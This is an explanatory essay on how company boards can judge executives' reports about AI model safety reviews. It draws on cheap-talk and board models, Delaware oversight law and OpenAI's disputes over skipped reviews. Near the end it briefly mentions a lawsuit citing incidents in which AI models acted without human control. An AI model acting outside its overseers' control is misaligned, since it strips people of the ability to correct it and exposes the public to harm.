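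Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The directors want safeguards that match the danger, and the chief executive wants them 0.1 lower. If the directors believed exact figures, a chief executive who knew the danger was 0.6 would report 0.5. The directors would expect this and add 0.1 back, so the chief executive would report an even lower figure. As each side kept adjusting, the directors would soon be unable to learn anything from exact figures.

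A vague report can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the chief executive can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The directors respond with safeguards at the middle of the reported range, either 0.35 or 0.85. A chief executive who knows the danger is 0.8 would like safeguards of 0.7. Because 0.85 is closer to that than 0.35 is, the chief executive does better by telling the truth. With a bias of 0.05, there are three possible reports. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the directors learn nothing from the report.

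Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem that reports take this form.

An honest report of "low risk" can mean anything from 0 to 0.7. Asking the chief executive for a more precise figure won't help, because the vagueness comes from the conflict of interest. Directors would do better to reduce that conflict, for example by not tying bonuses to launch dates.

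The model doesn't fit every kind of claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier research into two approaches, one in which people can say anything and another in which they can withhold evidence but can't fake it. The first approach fits a chief executive's opinion of how dangerous an AI system is, while the second fits a claim that the review board approved the system, once the directors ask to see the decision.

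### Why a strict board may hear less

Directors who get vague reports may respond by monitoring the chief executive more closely, but this can lead the chief executive to share even less. Adams and Ferreira (2005) explain why in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. In their model, directors advise the chief executive and also monitor, which here means imposing a different project from the one the chief executive prefers. They depend largely on the chief executive's information for both. A chief executive who shares it gets better advice, but is also more likely to be overruled, because well-informed directors have more to gain from stepping in.

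Independent directors are more willing to monitor, since their careers don't depend on the chief executive. Sharing information with them is therefore riskier. The chief executive shares it only if

V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v)

Here V is the uncertainty, without the directors' advice, about which project is best, and v is the uncertainty that remains after good advice. I is the directors' independence, from 0 to 1, and b is how much the chief executive values being in control. The left side is the benefit of better advice, and the right side is the net loss from the extra monitoring. If b is large enough, the chief executive tells the directors nothing when I is above a certain level.

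That level may be hard to reach. With the bias of 0.1 from the earlier example, V is about 0.083 and v about 0.031, so a fully independent board would lose the chief executive's information only if b were above about 1.7. In the same units, the chief executive's loss from the worst project between 0 and 1 would be about 1.2. The chief executive would have to care more about being in charge than about avoiding even the worst possible mistake, which is probably true of some chief executives.

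In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders sometimes do better with strict directors than with friendly ones, even though strict directors hear less from the chief executive. This can happen only if the directors have a good enough chance of learning the facts without the chief executive's help. Directors who can talk to evaluators therefore lose less by being strict, which is why OpenAI's promise of regular contact between its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and safety staff is valuable. But the model concerns what is best for shareholders, who don't bear all the harm from a dangerous release, so the public might want stricter directors than shareholders would choose.

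Another solution is to give the two jobs to different people. Several European countries have separate management and supervisory boards, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can do something similar within a single board. The SSC is a partial example because it oversees safety from a different legal entity, but two of its members can also attend the for-profit's board meetings. Attending helps them learn more, though executives may speak less freely in front of them.

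### The right to decide without the facts

The SSC can require OpenAI to halt a release. This would be formal authority, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines as the right to decide. The paper defines real authority as effective control over decisions, which often belongs to whoever has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn about several possible projects, at least one of which would be very bad for each of them. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing without them could be worse. A superior who learns the facts one time in ten therefore makes only a tenth of the decisions herself, even though she has the right to make them all.

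Overload and urgency further weaken a board's control. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who don't get involved until the annual report arrives, and then usually have to approve it. A safety committee that first hears of a model in the week of its release would be in a similar position. Having several superiors can also weaken control, because each gets only part of the benefit of investigating. OpenAI has three groups of directors with some responsibility for safety, so each might leave the hard questions to another.

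The result depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI releases. In the case where evidence is verifiable, Aghion and Tirole assume that each side's favourite project also benefits the other side to some extent. Under that assumption, approving a proposal without understanding it is better than doing nothing. If a release could cause a catastrophe, directors who know little about it may do better to refuse it. Refusing would give management a strong reason to inform them, but would also delay many harmless models.

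### When a second adviser helps

Murati learned something from Kwon that she could not have learned from Altman. Whether a second adviser generally helps depends on what the two advisers want and whether anyone can check their evidence.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study advisers with verifiable evidence. They find that a decision maker who knows which facts are relevant and what an adviser wants may not need a second adviser, because the decision maker can learn from what the first one withholds. A chief executive with a written approval from the review board would show it to doubtful directors, so one who doesn't show it probably doesn't have it. Directors who don't know that approvals come in writing can't draw that conclusion. Hearing from competing advisers doesn't generally make up for this, though it can if the advisers' interests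 are sufficiently opposed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition for full disclosure more simply. Whatever the truth is, someone who has the evidence must want others to know it. That condition fails at a developer where everyone who has seen a worrying test result wants the model released.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to have different people look for the evidence on each side, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains in a simpler form. A company can observe a decision more easily than the quality of the search behind it, so it rewards people according to the decision. Suppose an analyst must look for reasons both for and against a release, and earns a bonus if the findings change the plan. Once the analyst has found a strong reason against the release, finding an equally strong reason in favour would cancel it out and lose the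 bonus, so the analyst has no reason to keep looking. Assigning each side to a different person avoids this problem.

Beniers and colleagues add that the two should often search in turn. If both search at once and one finds something early, the other may give up unless the company pays extra. If they take turns, the company can set the second person's reward after seeing what the first has found. A developer could have the product team argue that a model is safe, then pay a separate team to find flaws. Searching in turn takes longer, or produces less evidence if the deadline is fixed. Both papers assume that nobody can hide or fake evidence, so the second team would need access to the raw test results.

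The case closest to Murati's is one in which the advisers can say anything. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, assume that two advisers both know the truth and speak one after the other in public, and that everyone knows their biases. They find the following:

- If both advisers lean the same way, the decision maker gains nothing by adding the more biased one.
- If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, provided that at least one is fairly moderate.
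- If both are extreme, they reveal nothing.

A badly chosen second adviser can make decisions worse. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, two advisers are biased in the same direction, by 1/40 and 1/9. In the outcome the paper describes, the decision maker's average squared error is about three times what it would be with the best possible report from the first adviser alone. The error is larger because the first adviser has to allow for what the second will say, which makes small differences harder to report credibly.

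*A model of expertise* (2001) analyzes a model in which two advisers never reveal everything in a single round, but may do so if they have opposing biases and can rebut each other. That is a good argument for letting a dissenting reviewer answer the chief executive in front of the directors, instead of sending a memo that the chief executive answers later.

These results suggest that asking a second vice president with the same launch bonus adds little. Asking a moderately cautious member of the safety staff adds more, and so might asking a lawyer, who is likely to worry about being blamed for a skipped review. Krishna and Morgan also note that two opinions are clearly better than one if neither adviser knows about the other. A manager should therefore ask the lawyer, "What did you advise about this model?" before mentioning what the chief executive said.

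Sometimes each adviser knows only part of the answer, as when a lawyer knows the rules and an engineer knows the model. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl find that such advisers reveal nothing to a single listener under the paper's assumptions, but can reveal everything to several. The first result is too pessimistic to take literally, but it gives some support to having the lawyer and the engineer report to the whole review board rather than to one executive who passes on a summary.

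### Three people, one source

The worked example treated the chief executive's mistakes and the lawyer's as unrelated. If one person simply repeats another, the calculation changes completely.

Suppose a colleague says there was no exemption, and is four times as likely to say this when it's true as when it's false. Starting from even odds, the report raises the chance that there was no exemption to 80%. Three equally reliable colleagues who each looked into it separately would raise it to 98%. But if the second and third are only repeating what the first told them, the chance stays at 80%, because they would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

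The independent directors could easily have mistaken one source for two in 2023. Sutskever's section on GPT-4 Turbo came from Murati, so a director who heard the story from both of them had only one source for it.

His memo is still useful evidence of what Murati was saying at the time. It shows that she gave her account well before the trial and before she ran a competing company, which makes it less likely that she invented it later. The screenshots are also better evidence than a retelling, because a genuine message from Altman shows what he wrote regardless of who forwarded it. But Murati chose which messages to pass on, and others in the same conversation might have changed how the selected ones read.

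Sutskever said in his deposition that second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but that it is "an invitation for further investigation". That is sensible, because directors can use a second-hand story to work out whom to call. The memo named another possible witness, Peter Welinder, but as far as Sutskever knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder about it.

### What agreement and silence are worth

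Directors often hear the same thing from every executive. This may be because it's true, because the executives share incentives, or because they agreed beforehand on what to say. Directors can learn a lot from agreement only if at least some executives would have said something else if the facts had been different.

According to Sutskever, after the directors removed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's executives met them and said the company would be destroyed if he didn't return. The executives may well have been right, but nobody found out, because he returned within days. Those with shares stood to lose money, and some executives had presumably discussed the crisis with one another before the meeting. Their agreement was strong evidence that they wanted Altman back, but weaker evidence that the company would have been destroyed without him.

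Agreement is more convincing when it goes against someone's interests. If the executive in charge of a launch and the safety researcher who wants to delay it both say that a test went badly, the directors can be fairly sure that it did.

A reviewer's silence is better evidence that a release is safe when the reviewer would be likely to report a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious problem that a reviewer would know about. If the reviewer would report it nine times out of ten, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a problem to about 2%. If the reviewer is afraid of being fired and would report it only one time in five, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 17%. Directors who hear "no concerns" can't tell how much that should reassure them unless they know how the company treats people who raise concerns.

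At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms, so a member who wants to be reappointed has a reason to keep doubts private. Sutskever's memo claimed that Altman retaliated against Murati. Even if the claim was untrue, colleagues who believed it may have kept quiet, so the directors should have given less weight to their silence.

A missing record is easier to interpret when the rules require one. If the SAG must record a decision on every covered model, a missing record means somebody broke the rule, lost the record or decided the model wasn't covered. The directors have reason to ask about all three.

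### Reputation and honest confusion

Most of these models describe a single conversation, but directors and executives deal with each other for years. *A Theory of Advocates* considers an adviser with a known bias who helps with a series of decisions. The decision maker gradually learns how accurate the advice is, so the adviser has less to gain by slanting it.

Discovering one false claim can greatly reduce how much someone should trust a person's other claims. In the worked example, the manager might have thought the chief executive was equally likely to be careful, making false claims 5% of the time, or careless, making them 55% of the time. The average is the original 30%. After catching one false claim, the manager should think the chief executive is about 92% likely to be careless, and should expect about 51% of further claims to be false. Toner's discovery that the DSB had approved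 one GPT-4 enhancement, not three, could reasonably have made her doubt Altman's other reports, even those she couldn't check.

Reputation protects against false reports only if somebody eventually learns the truth. A chief executive who falsely claims an exemption for a model that then causes no harm may never be caught, and would then look as reliable as before. Reputation is also a weak protection when one release is worth more to an executive than years of being trusted.

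Concern for reputation can make reports worse, too. Krishna and Morgan describe earlier research in which experts speak in turn and want to look right, so the later ones ignore what they know and follow the first. A junior evaluator with a surprising result could do the same after hearing a senior colleague call the model safe. A review board could reduce this by collecting written opinions before its members meet.

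The models fit honest confusion less well. In Crawford and Sobel's model and in Krishna and Morgan's, the advisers know the danger exactly. Nobody knew GPT-4's risks that well in 2022, when the DSB was still working out its methods. But confusion doesn't necessarily change the conclusions. Adams and Ferreira note that their model is in many ways equivalent to one in which directors give truthful advice and the chief executive misreads it. The answer in the worked example is also the same for a lie and a mistake, because the manager needs to know only how often the claim is false.

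The remedy depends on the cause. If a chief executive misunderstood the lawyers, a written copy of their advice would help, but removing a launch bonus would not.

### What happens in experiments

Experiments suggest that people are more honest and less strategic than the models assume. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, most participants showed some reluctance to lie. Telling listeners about an adviser's incentives could improve communication but didn't guarantee unbiased advice, so directors who know about an executive's launch bonus shouldn't assume they can fully correct for it.

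Minozzi and Woon (2019) tested the value of second opinions by varying the number of advisers, the size of their biases and whether those biases pointed the same way. Decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, even when the advisers had opposing interests. In every version of the experiment, they still learned more than theory predicts. Advisers seem to have exaggerated in the direction they preferred, and decision makers recognised this and adjusted for it.

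This makes it harder to rely on Krishna and Morgan's advice about opposing advisers. Vespa and Wilson's *Communication with Multiple Senders* also reports a shortfall from theory. It tested decisions with several advisers and more than one dimension, where full revelation is generally possible in theory. Participants achieved it only in particular versions of the experiment and usually passed on partial information.

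But participants in these experiments could only talk. They couldn't do anything like call the lawyer and ask for the original email. The results give good reason to expect little from another opinion, but they don't count against a second source who can produce a record.

### What directors say about their information

Adams later tested the friendly-boards theory by asking directors about their work. For *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (2009), she surveyed all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives, including deputies, of companies listed in Sweden in 2005. She received replies from 502 directors and 126 chief executives, covering 250 of the 286 companies. Statistics Sweden removed the names before she saw the answers, which should have made people more willing to criticise their colleagues.

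Directors thought about a recent strategic decision and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). These were their average answers:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| The board usually makes final decisions on strategy | 4.95 |
| I received sufficient information from management | 4.8 |
| The chief executive often asks me for advice | 3.96 |
| I am friends with the chief executive | 3.46 |
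| I spend more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy | 2.5 |

Overall, directors were fairly satisfied with their information. Those whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed, and this held after Adams controlled for company size, industry and the director's experience. Among directors who worked in the same industry as the company, those who mainly monitored felt less informed. This fits the theory, since these directors should easily understand what management tells them.

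The survey can't show that monitoring causes executives to withhold information. Directors may instead monitor more because they feel poorly informed, or a chief executive may seek advice from directors who already know the business well. Adams also measured opinions only once and in one country, where a board can include at most one senior manager.

Adams summarises other research that points in a similar direction. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that company performance worsened when boards added outsiders and information was hard to obtain, a difficulty they estimated from analysts' forecasts. Schmidt found that takeovers earned higher returns when directors had social ties to the chief executive and the company particularly needed advice. But these studies measure profits and share prices, and a friendly board that helps a company choose acquisitions might judge a model's safety poorly.

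The survey gives only indirect evidence about dissent, because directors can voice their views without opposing the chief executive or ever voting no. Directors who felt well informed were more likely to have a strong view about the decision and to voice it. Directors who mainly monitored felt that they took less part in discussions. If the same is true at AI developers, a safety committee that gets little information may raise few objections, and management could mistake this for approval.

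The average of 4.8 for sufficient information is the least reassuring number in the survey, because directors can't account for missing information they don't know about. Before Toner's discovery about the GPT-4 enhancements, an OpenAI director could have sincerely rated the company a 6 on this question.

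## When directors may rely on an officer's word and when they must look further

Directors can't test a model themselves or attend every meeting of the review board, so they mostly have to rely on what officers tell them. Delaware law protects directors who do so in good faith. That protection gets much weaker once someone with first-hand knowledge has contradicted the officer, although directors who ignore the contradiction very rarely have to pay damages.

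### What section 141(e) protects

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on what its officers, employees and board committees present to it. Directors can also rely in good faith on outsiders such as law firms if the company chose the outsider with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the outsider's expertise.

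When directors rely on officers, the statutory wording requires only good faith. This protects directors less than it seems to, because good faith is the trickiest of the requirements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). A director who accepts an obviously doubtful story will struggle to show good faith. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) describes the defence as protecting directors who rely on experts reasonably as well as in good faith.

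Suppose the chief executive tells the directors that the general counsel has exempted a model from review, and the general counsel denies it. Both are officers, so the directors could normally rely on either, but they can't believe both. They could sensibly take the general counsel's word about the general counsel's own advice and send the model to review. Approving the release on the chief executive's word, without asking any questions, would be much harder to defend.

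The closest case is that of Clovis Oncology, which had nothing on sale in 2014 and was testing a lung cancer drug called Roci. Under the trial's rules, a patient counted as responding only after a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Managers publicly reported a response rate of about 60%, which included unconfirmed responses. The Securities and Exchange Commission later put the confirmed rate at 40%.

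The stockholders who sued alleged that the directors had seen the discrepancy in their own papers. Some slides labelled the figures as unconfirmed, and one compared Roci's mixed rate with a rival drug's confirmed rate. Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote in a footnote that relying on management would have been unreasonable given those slides and the pressure to catch up with the rival. Section 141(e) therefore couldn't end the case at that stage. The competitive pressure is relevant to AI developers because an officer racing a competitor to market has an obvious reason to overstate results.

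A contradiction doesn't stop directors from relying on an officer about everything else, and it doesn't oblige them to find the truth. If they ask the general counsel and the review board and get false answers they have no reason to doubt, section 141(e) should protect them again.

### Two kinds of oversight claim

Section 141(e) gives directors a defence. The duty they might breach comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Experts had told its directors that the company's practices were contestable but lawful, and an outside auditor had found no serious weakness in its controls. The judge, William Allen, saw no evidence that relying on those reports was unreasonable. He approved a settlement that required the company to improve its oversight but did not require any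 director to pay.

Allen also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reasonable reporting system exists, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard and divided it into two claims. A stockholder can allege that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one but consciously failed to monitor it, which usually means ignoring a red flag.

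*Stone* concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million because employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. An outside auditor's report documented that the directors had approved compliance policies and received regular reports from the staff responsible. The court dismissed the case even though the compliance system had missed the problem.

The court also held that a failure of oversight is disloyalty, not just carelessness. This makes claims harder to bring because the plaintiff must show bad faith. But directors who lose face a greater risk of paying damages, since a company's charter can protect them from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, according to the State of Delaware's corporate law website.

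### What the directors heard at Blue Bell and Boeing

In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell, a company that makes little else, killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, describes how little its directors allegedly knew. Managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014. The only remark about sanitation in that year's board minutes is a vice president's report in September that an outside audit "went well". The directors first discussed listeria two days after the first recall, and then left the response to management.

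Blue Bell's directors pointed to the company's safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because these informed managers but didn't require them to report to the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule about which reports must reach it. The vice president's remark about the audit may have been accurate, but the directors heard good news and never received the lab results. The same could easily happen when a chief executive tells directors that a model's review "went well".

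Boeing's directors faced both claims after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed stockholders to argue that the directors had no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). After the first crash, the chief executive told the directors that the aircraft was safe, and they allegedly accepted this without investigating. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes. The parties settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a new safety committee of independent directors.

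At Clovis, only the second kind of claim survived. The directors had a regulatory compliance committee and discussed the trial at every meeting, so Slights thought it hard to say that they had no system. But they had allegedly watched management break the trial's rules and done nothing.

The rulings on Blue Bell, Clovis and the two crashes came before trial, when a judge has to assume that the stockholders' account is true. They show what directors may have to answer for, but the courts did not find that any director had acted in bad faith.

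In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors again and filled 95 pages with warnings from reports to the board. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case in August. The directors had discussed safety at every meeting, and their safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Many of the warnings concerned ordinary business risks, and others had nothing to do with the missing bolts or came with management's plans to fix the problem. Zurn called them "yellow flags" and cited the defendants' argument that red flags lose their meaning if every warning counts as one.

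The ruling is less convincing on missing records. The workers had made no record of removing the bolts, and the board had received reports that regulators had sent Boeing letters of investigation and formal notices. The stockholders said that some of these concerned missing removal records, but Zurn held that they weren't red flags on that subject because the stockholders hadn't shown that the directors knew what the notices were about. A director who never asks what a regulator's letter is about may therefore be in a safer legal position than one who does.

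### Applying the test to a disputed release

Suppose a chief executive tells the directors that the review board approved a model, and a member of the review board tells them it did not. The directors do nothing, the company releases the model, and the model causes serious harm. A stockholder who sues the directors has to win several arguments.

Model safety is surely central to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little apart from their models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and suggests that any company that increasingly runs its operations through AI agents may be in a position like Blue Bell's. Alphabet and Microsoft wouldn't have a very strong argument in saying that AI is only one of their many businesses, because Boeing also makes military aircraft and satellites, and its size didn't protect its directors in 2021.

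It would be difficult to show that OpenAI's directors had no reporting system, because the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports from management and has regular contact with safety staff. Delaware judges don't ask at this stage whether a system works well. They dismissed a suit over General Motors' ignition switches because the stockholders were in effect arguing that the company's system for reporting risks to directors should have been better.

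A stockholder's best reply is that the SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit's directors need a system of their own. A court might disregard this distinction, as the judges did in Blue Bell when they treated the parent company and the separate legal entity that made the ice cream as one business. A claim that directors had no system would be more promising against a developer whose directors hear about safety only when management chooses to mention it. Some published frameworks describe only that arrangement.

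A contradiction between leaders' accounts is probably a red flag if it reaches the directors. Murati, an officer, knew in 2023 that Altman's and Kwon's accounts differed, but her knowledge didn't by itself warn the board. The three GPT-4 enhancements are a better example because Toner, a director, found out that only one had approval.

The directors could answer that colleagues often misremember conversations, and that a red flag must point to a violation of law or a serious harm to the company. This answer is fair when the disagreement is about how well a test went, but much weaker when the disagreement is about whether a required approval exists, since the directors can settle that by asking for one document. The stockholder would still have to connect the warning to the harm, and would probably fail if the review board had refused approval over concerns about biological weapons and the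 model later leaked customers' data.

Bad faith is the hardest part to prove, because the stockholder must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Directors who asked one question and too readily accepted a poor answer were careless, which isn't enough. Even reckless directors could escape liability, since Zurn's opinion requires more than gross negligence for bad faith. The best evidence would be minutes showing that the directors heard both accounts and moved on to the next item. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's directors acted on what they had heard by removing the chief executive, whatever the faults of their process.

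### When breaking a company's own rules breaks the law

Delaware judges separate legal risk from business risk. Directors may take business risks, even foolish ones, but may not knowingly let the company break the law. Zurn's 2026 opinion cites an earlier ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk. This distinction is probably the strongest objection to the whole argument. During OpenAI's disputes in 2022 and 2023, no statute required a developer to submit a model to its review board, so the directors could have called skipping the review a business decision.

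Directors have a duty to set up reporting on their company's central risks, but if they ignore a particular warning, a court will usually ask which law the company was breaking. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the duty of oversight fills the gap where no statute fits a company's use of AI, but that seems too optimistic after the August ruling.

California's SB 53 now applies to some of these cases, because it penalises large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. A chief executive's false report that a review took place could therefore hide a violation of law from the directors. Clovis is a useful precedent because it also involved rules the company had chosen for itself. The company could have chosen other rules for its drug trial, but once it had adopted these, the drug's approval depended on following them.

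SB 53 still leaves three gaps:

- It reaches a skipped review only if the published framework required that review.
- Unclear wording helps directors as well as companies. OpenAI called its own safeguard rule ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A director who honestly accepted the company's reading would not be acting in bad faith, even if a court later rejected it.
- Its fines are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, so the serious damage would have to come from somewhere else, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

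The European Union's AI Act adds a larger threat, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies that provide general-purpose models. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors of companies deploying self-improving AI are already exposed under the *Caremark* cases, and it compares that exposure with SB 53's requirements. The claim is reasonable if "exposed" means that a stockholder could sue with a serious argument, but not if it means that the stockholder would probably win.

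### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Although the OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, Delaware Code section 141(j) applies the rules for directors to nonprofits, with some changes, so members of the SSC can normally use section 141(e) too. But section 141(e) covers statements by "the corporation's officers or employees", and the people who report to the SSC mostly work for the for-profit, which is a different corporation. If a court read this wording strictly, the committee would have to treat them as outsiders and could rely on them only if it reasonably believed they had the relevant expertise. A chief executive describing legal advice might not have that expertise.

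A nonprofit's directors also owe their loyalty to its purpose rather than to profit. A skipped review could harm the Foundation's mission even if the release made a lot of money, whereas a stockholder in an ordinary company would have to show a loss. But few people can enforce this duty. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue, and perhaps a fellow director can too. Musk's case shows how hard it is for a founder and donor to win.

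Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group PBC, must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit in the charter and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. As an exception, OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in safety decisions. Directors generally meet their duty to balance these interests if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that at least some sensible people would approve. Directors who knew that the chief executive's account was disputed but didn't investigate might not count as informed.

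Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over this balance. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Many funds could meet the lower threshold at Anthropic, but OpenAI isn't listed, so probably only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few large investors could sue there. Getting the balance wrong doesn't normally count as bad faith, so a court might order the directors to change course but is unlikely to award damages.

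### Who can bring an oversight claim, and why most fail

An oversight claim has no 2% threshold, but it belongs to the company, which receives any damages. A stockholder can bring it only through a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, and must first ask the directors to sue or show that asking would be pointless because too many of them could not judge the matter impartially. A stockholder must also have held shares when the conduct took place, so people who bought Anthropic's shares when it listed in November 2026 generally couldn't sue over earlier reviews.

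Judges assess each director's impartiality separately. In the Blue Bell case, the lower court dismissed one claim because the plaintiff had shown a lack of impartiality for seven directors and needed eight. The Supreme Court added W.J. Rankin because he had worked his way up from assistant to finance chief under the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. Under this method, a warning known to only one or two directors usually won't support a red-flag claim. A director who hears conflicting accounts of a review should therefore tell the others, preferably in writing.

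Stockholders must also allege specific facts before they can demand evidence through the lawsuit. To find those facts, they rely on a separate right to inspect company records, which the Clovis plaintiffs used to obtain about 3,000 pages. Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited that right to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Stockholders probably could not have used it to obtain the Slack message in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute unless somebody had put the message in the board's papers.

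For these reasons, most claims end before any witness testifies. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026 that the July 2025 trial of an $8 billion claim over Meta was perhaps the first *Caremark* trial of a public company's director. The case settled on the trial's second day. Since then, the August Boeing ruling has, if anything, made the law more favourable to directors, according to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

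As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes directors' decisions about adopting AI as well insulated in Australia and Ireland, where a dissatisfied stockholder faces an "uphill battle" even to get into court. But adopting AI is a more ordinary business choice than ignoring a missing safety review, so the two are only partly comparable.

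A stockholder sued over a frontier developer's AI work in November 2026. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports the allegation that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was training its models unlawfully. The suit names 13 directors and officers and concerns pirated works and recordings of people's voices, according to *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The allegations are unproven and don't concern safety reviews. The choice of subject makes sense, however, because the plaintiff can allege violations of copyright and privacy laws, while a safety claim might not involve a broken law. No derivative suit over a skipped model review seems to be public.

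People who don't own shares have to use other laws. In the same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which models acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not damages. The groups don't have to prove that any director acted in bad faith, but they are suing the companies, and the suit doesn't enforce the directors' duties.

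### What a reasonable inquiry looks like

The law asks so little of directors that avoiding liability is a poor standard for deciding how hard to look. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends that boards assign responsibility for critical risks, have a way to escalate problems and keep a record made at the time. For conflicting accounts of a safety review, the directors could do this in a day or two:

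1. **Choose one director to ask the questions.** This should be someone who doesn't work for the company and has no close tie to either officer. A member of the SSC would be a natural choice at OpenAI.
2. **Ask each source directly and separately.** The director asks the general counsel what the legal advice was and the review board what it decided. The officer who reported the exemption should say where it came from and when.
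3. **Get the documents.** The most useful are the review board's decision, any written legal advice and the original message in which the officer claimed the exemption. A summary from the officer's staff is no substitute.
4. **Hold the release meanwhile.** The directors would be waiting only for a document that ought to exist already.
5. **Show the officer what the others said.** Altman had no such chance with Sutskever's memo, and an officer may have an innocent explanation.
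6. **Record the result.** The minutes should say who answered, which documents the director saw, what remains uncertain and why the directors let the release go ahead or stopped it.

To do this for GPT-4 Turbo, the directors would have had to call Kwon and Altman, send a request to the Deployment Safety Board and read perhaps three documents. If the accounts still conflicted, they could have sent the model for review, as Murati did.

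If directors investigated every disagreement between managers this way, they would soon be running the company, and officers might start rehearsing their answers. Directors should therefore make the inquiry routine only for claims that an approval or exemption exists. Disagreements about how dangerous a model is need a different approach, because no single document can settle them.

Holding a release could also be expensive if a rival is about to launch, but an officer who can produce the approval can end the delay within an hour. If it takes much longer, the directors have learned that the approval was never written down or never given, which they should know before the release.

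## Ways to check what management says

An inquiry of this kind starts only after someone notices that two accounts differ. Murati noticed in 2023 because she happened to ask Kwon, and a busier executive might not have asked. A developer can also run checks that don't depend on anyone being suspicious. Six seem worth having, and the two easiest would probably have settled two of OpenAI's three disputes. Each check works against some kinds of misleading report (lies, half-truths, omissions, misunderstandings and misreports of someone else's view) but is nearly useless against others.

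### Written coverage decisions

The simplest check is a one-page form. Whoever decides whether a model needs review records the decision on the form, signs it and sends it directly to the review board. Nobody can file a form on someone else's behalf, so a chief executive who wants to rely on legal advice has to get the lawyer to file one.

For a model like GPT-4 Turbo, an invented form might look like this:

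- **Change:** a faster version of an approved model, at about a third of the price, for all business customers
- **Decision:** no full review needed
- **Rule applied:** the exemption for compressed models, with the version and date of the framework
- **Facts relied on:** danger-test scores no higher than the old model's, with a link to the results
- **Not considered:** whether the lower price makes misuse easier
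- **Signed:** one named person, with the date and time
- **Expires:** after 90 days, or when the model changes

Under the written-exemption rule, a member of the review board would sign the exemption. A developer that lets managers or lawyers decide can use the same form, but the form then records the judgment of someone who may want the release to go ahead.

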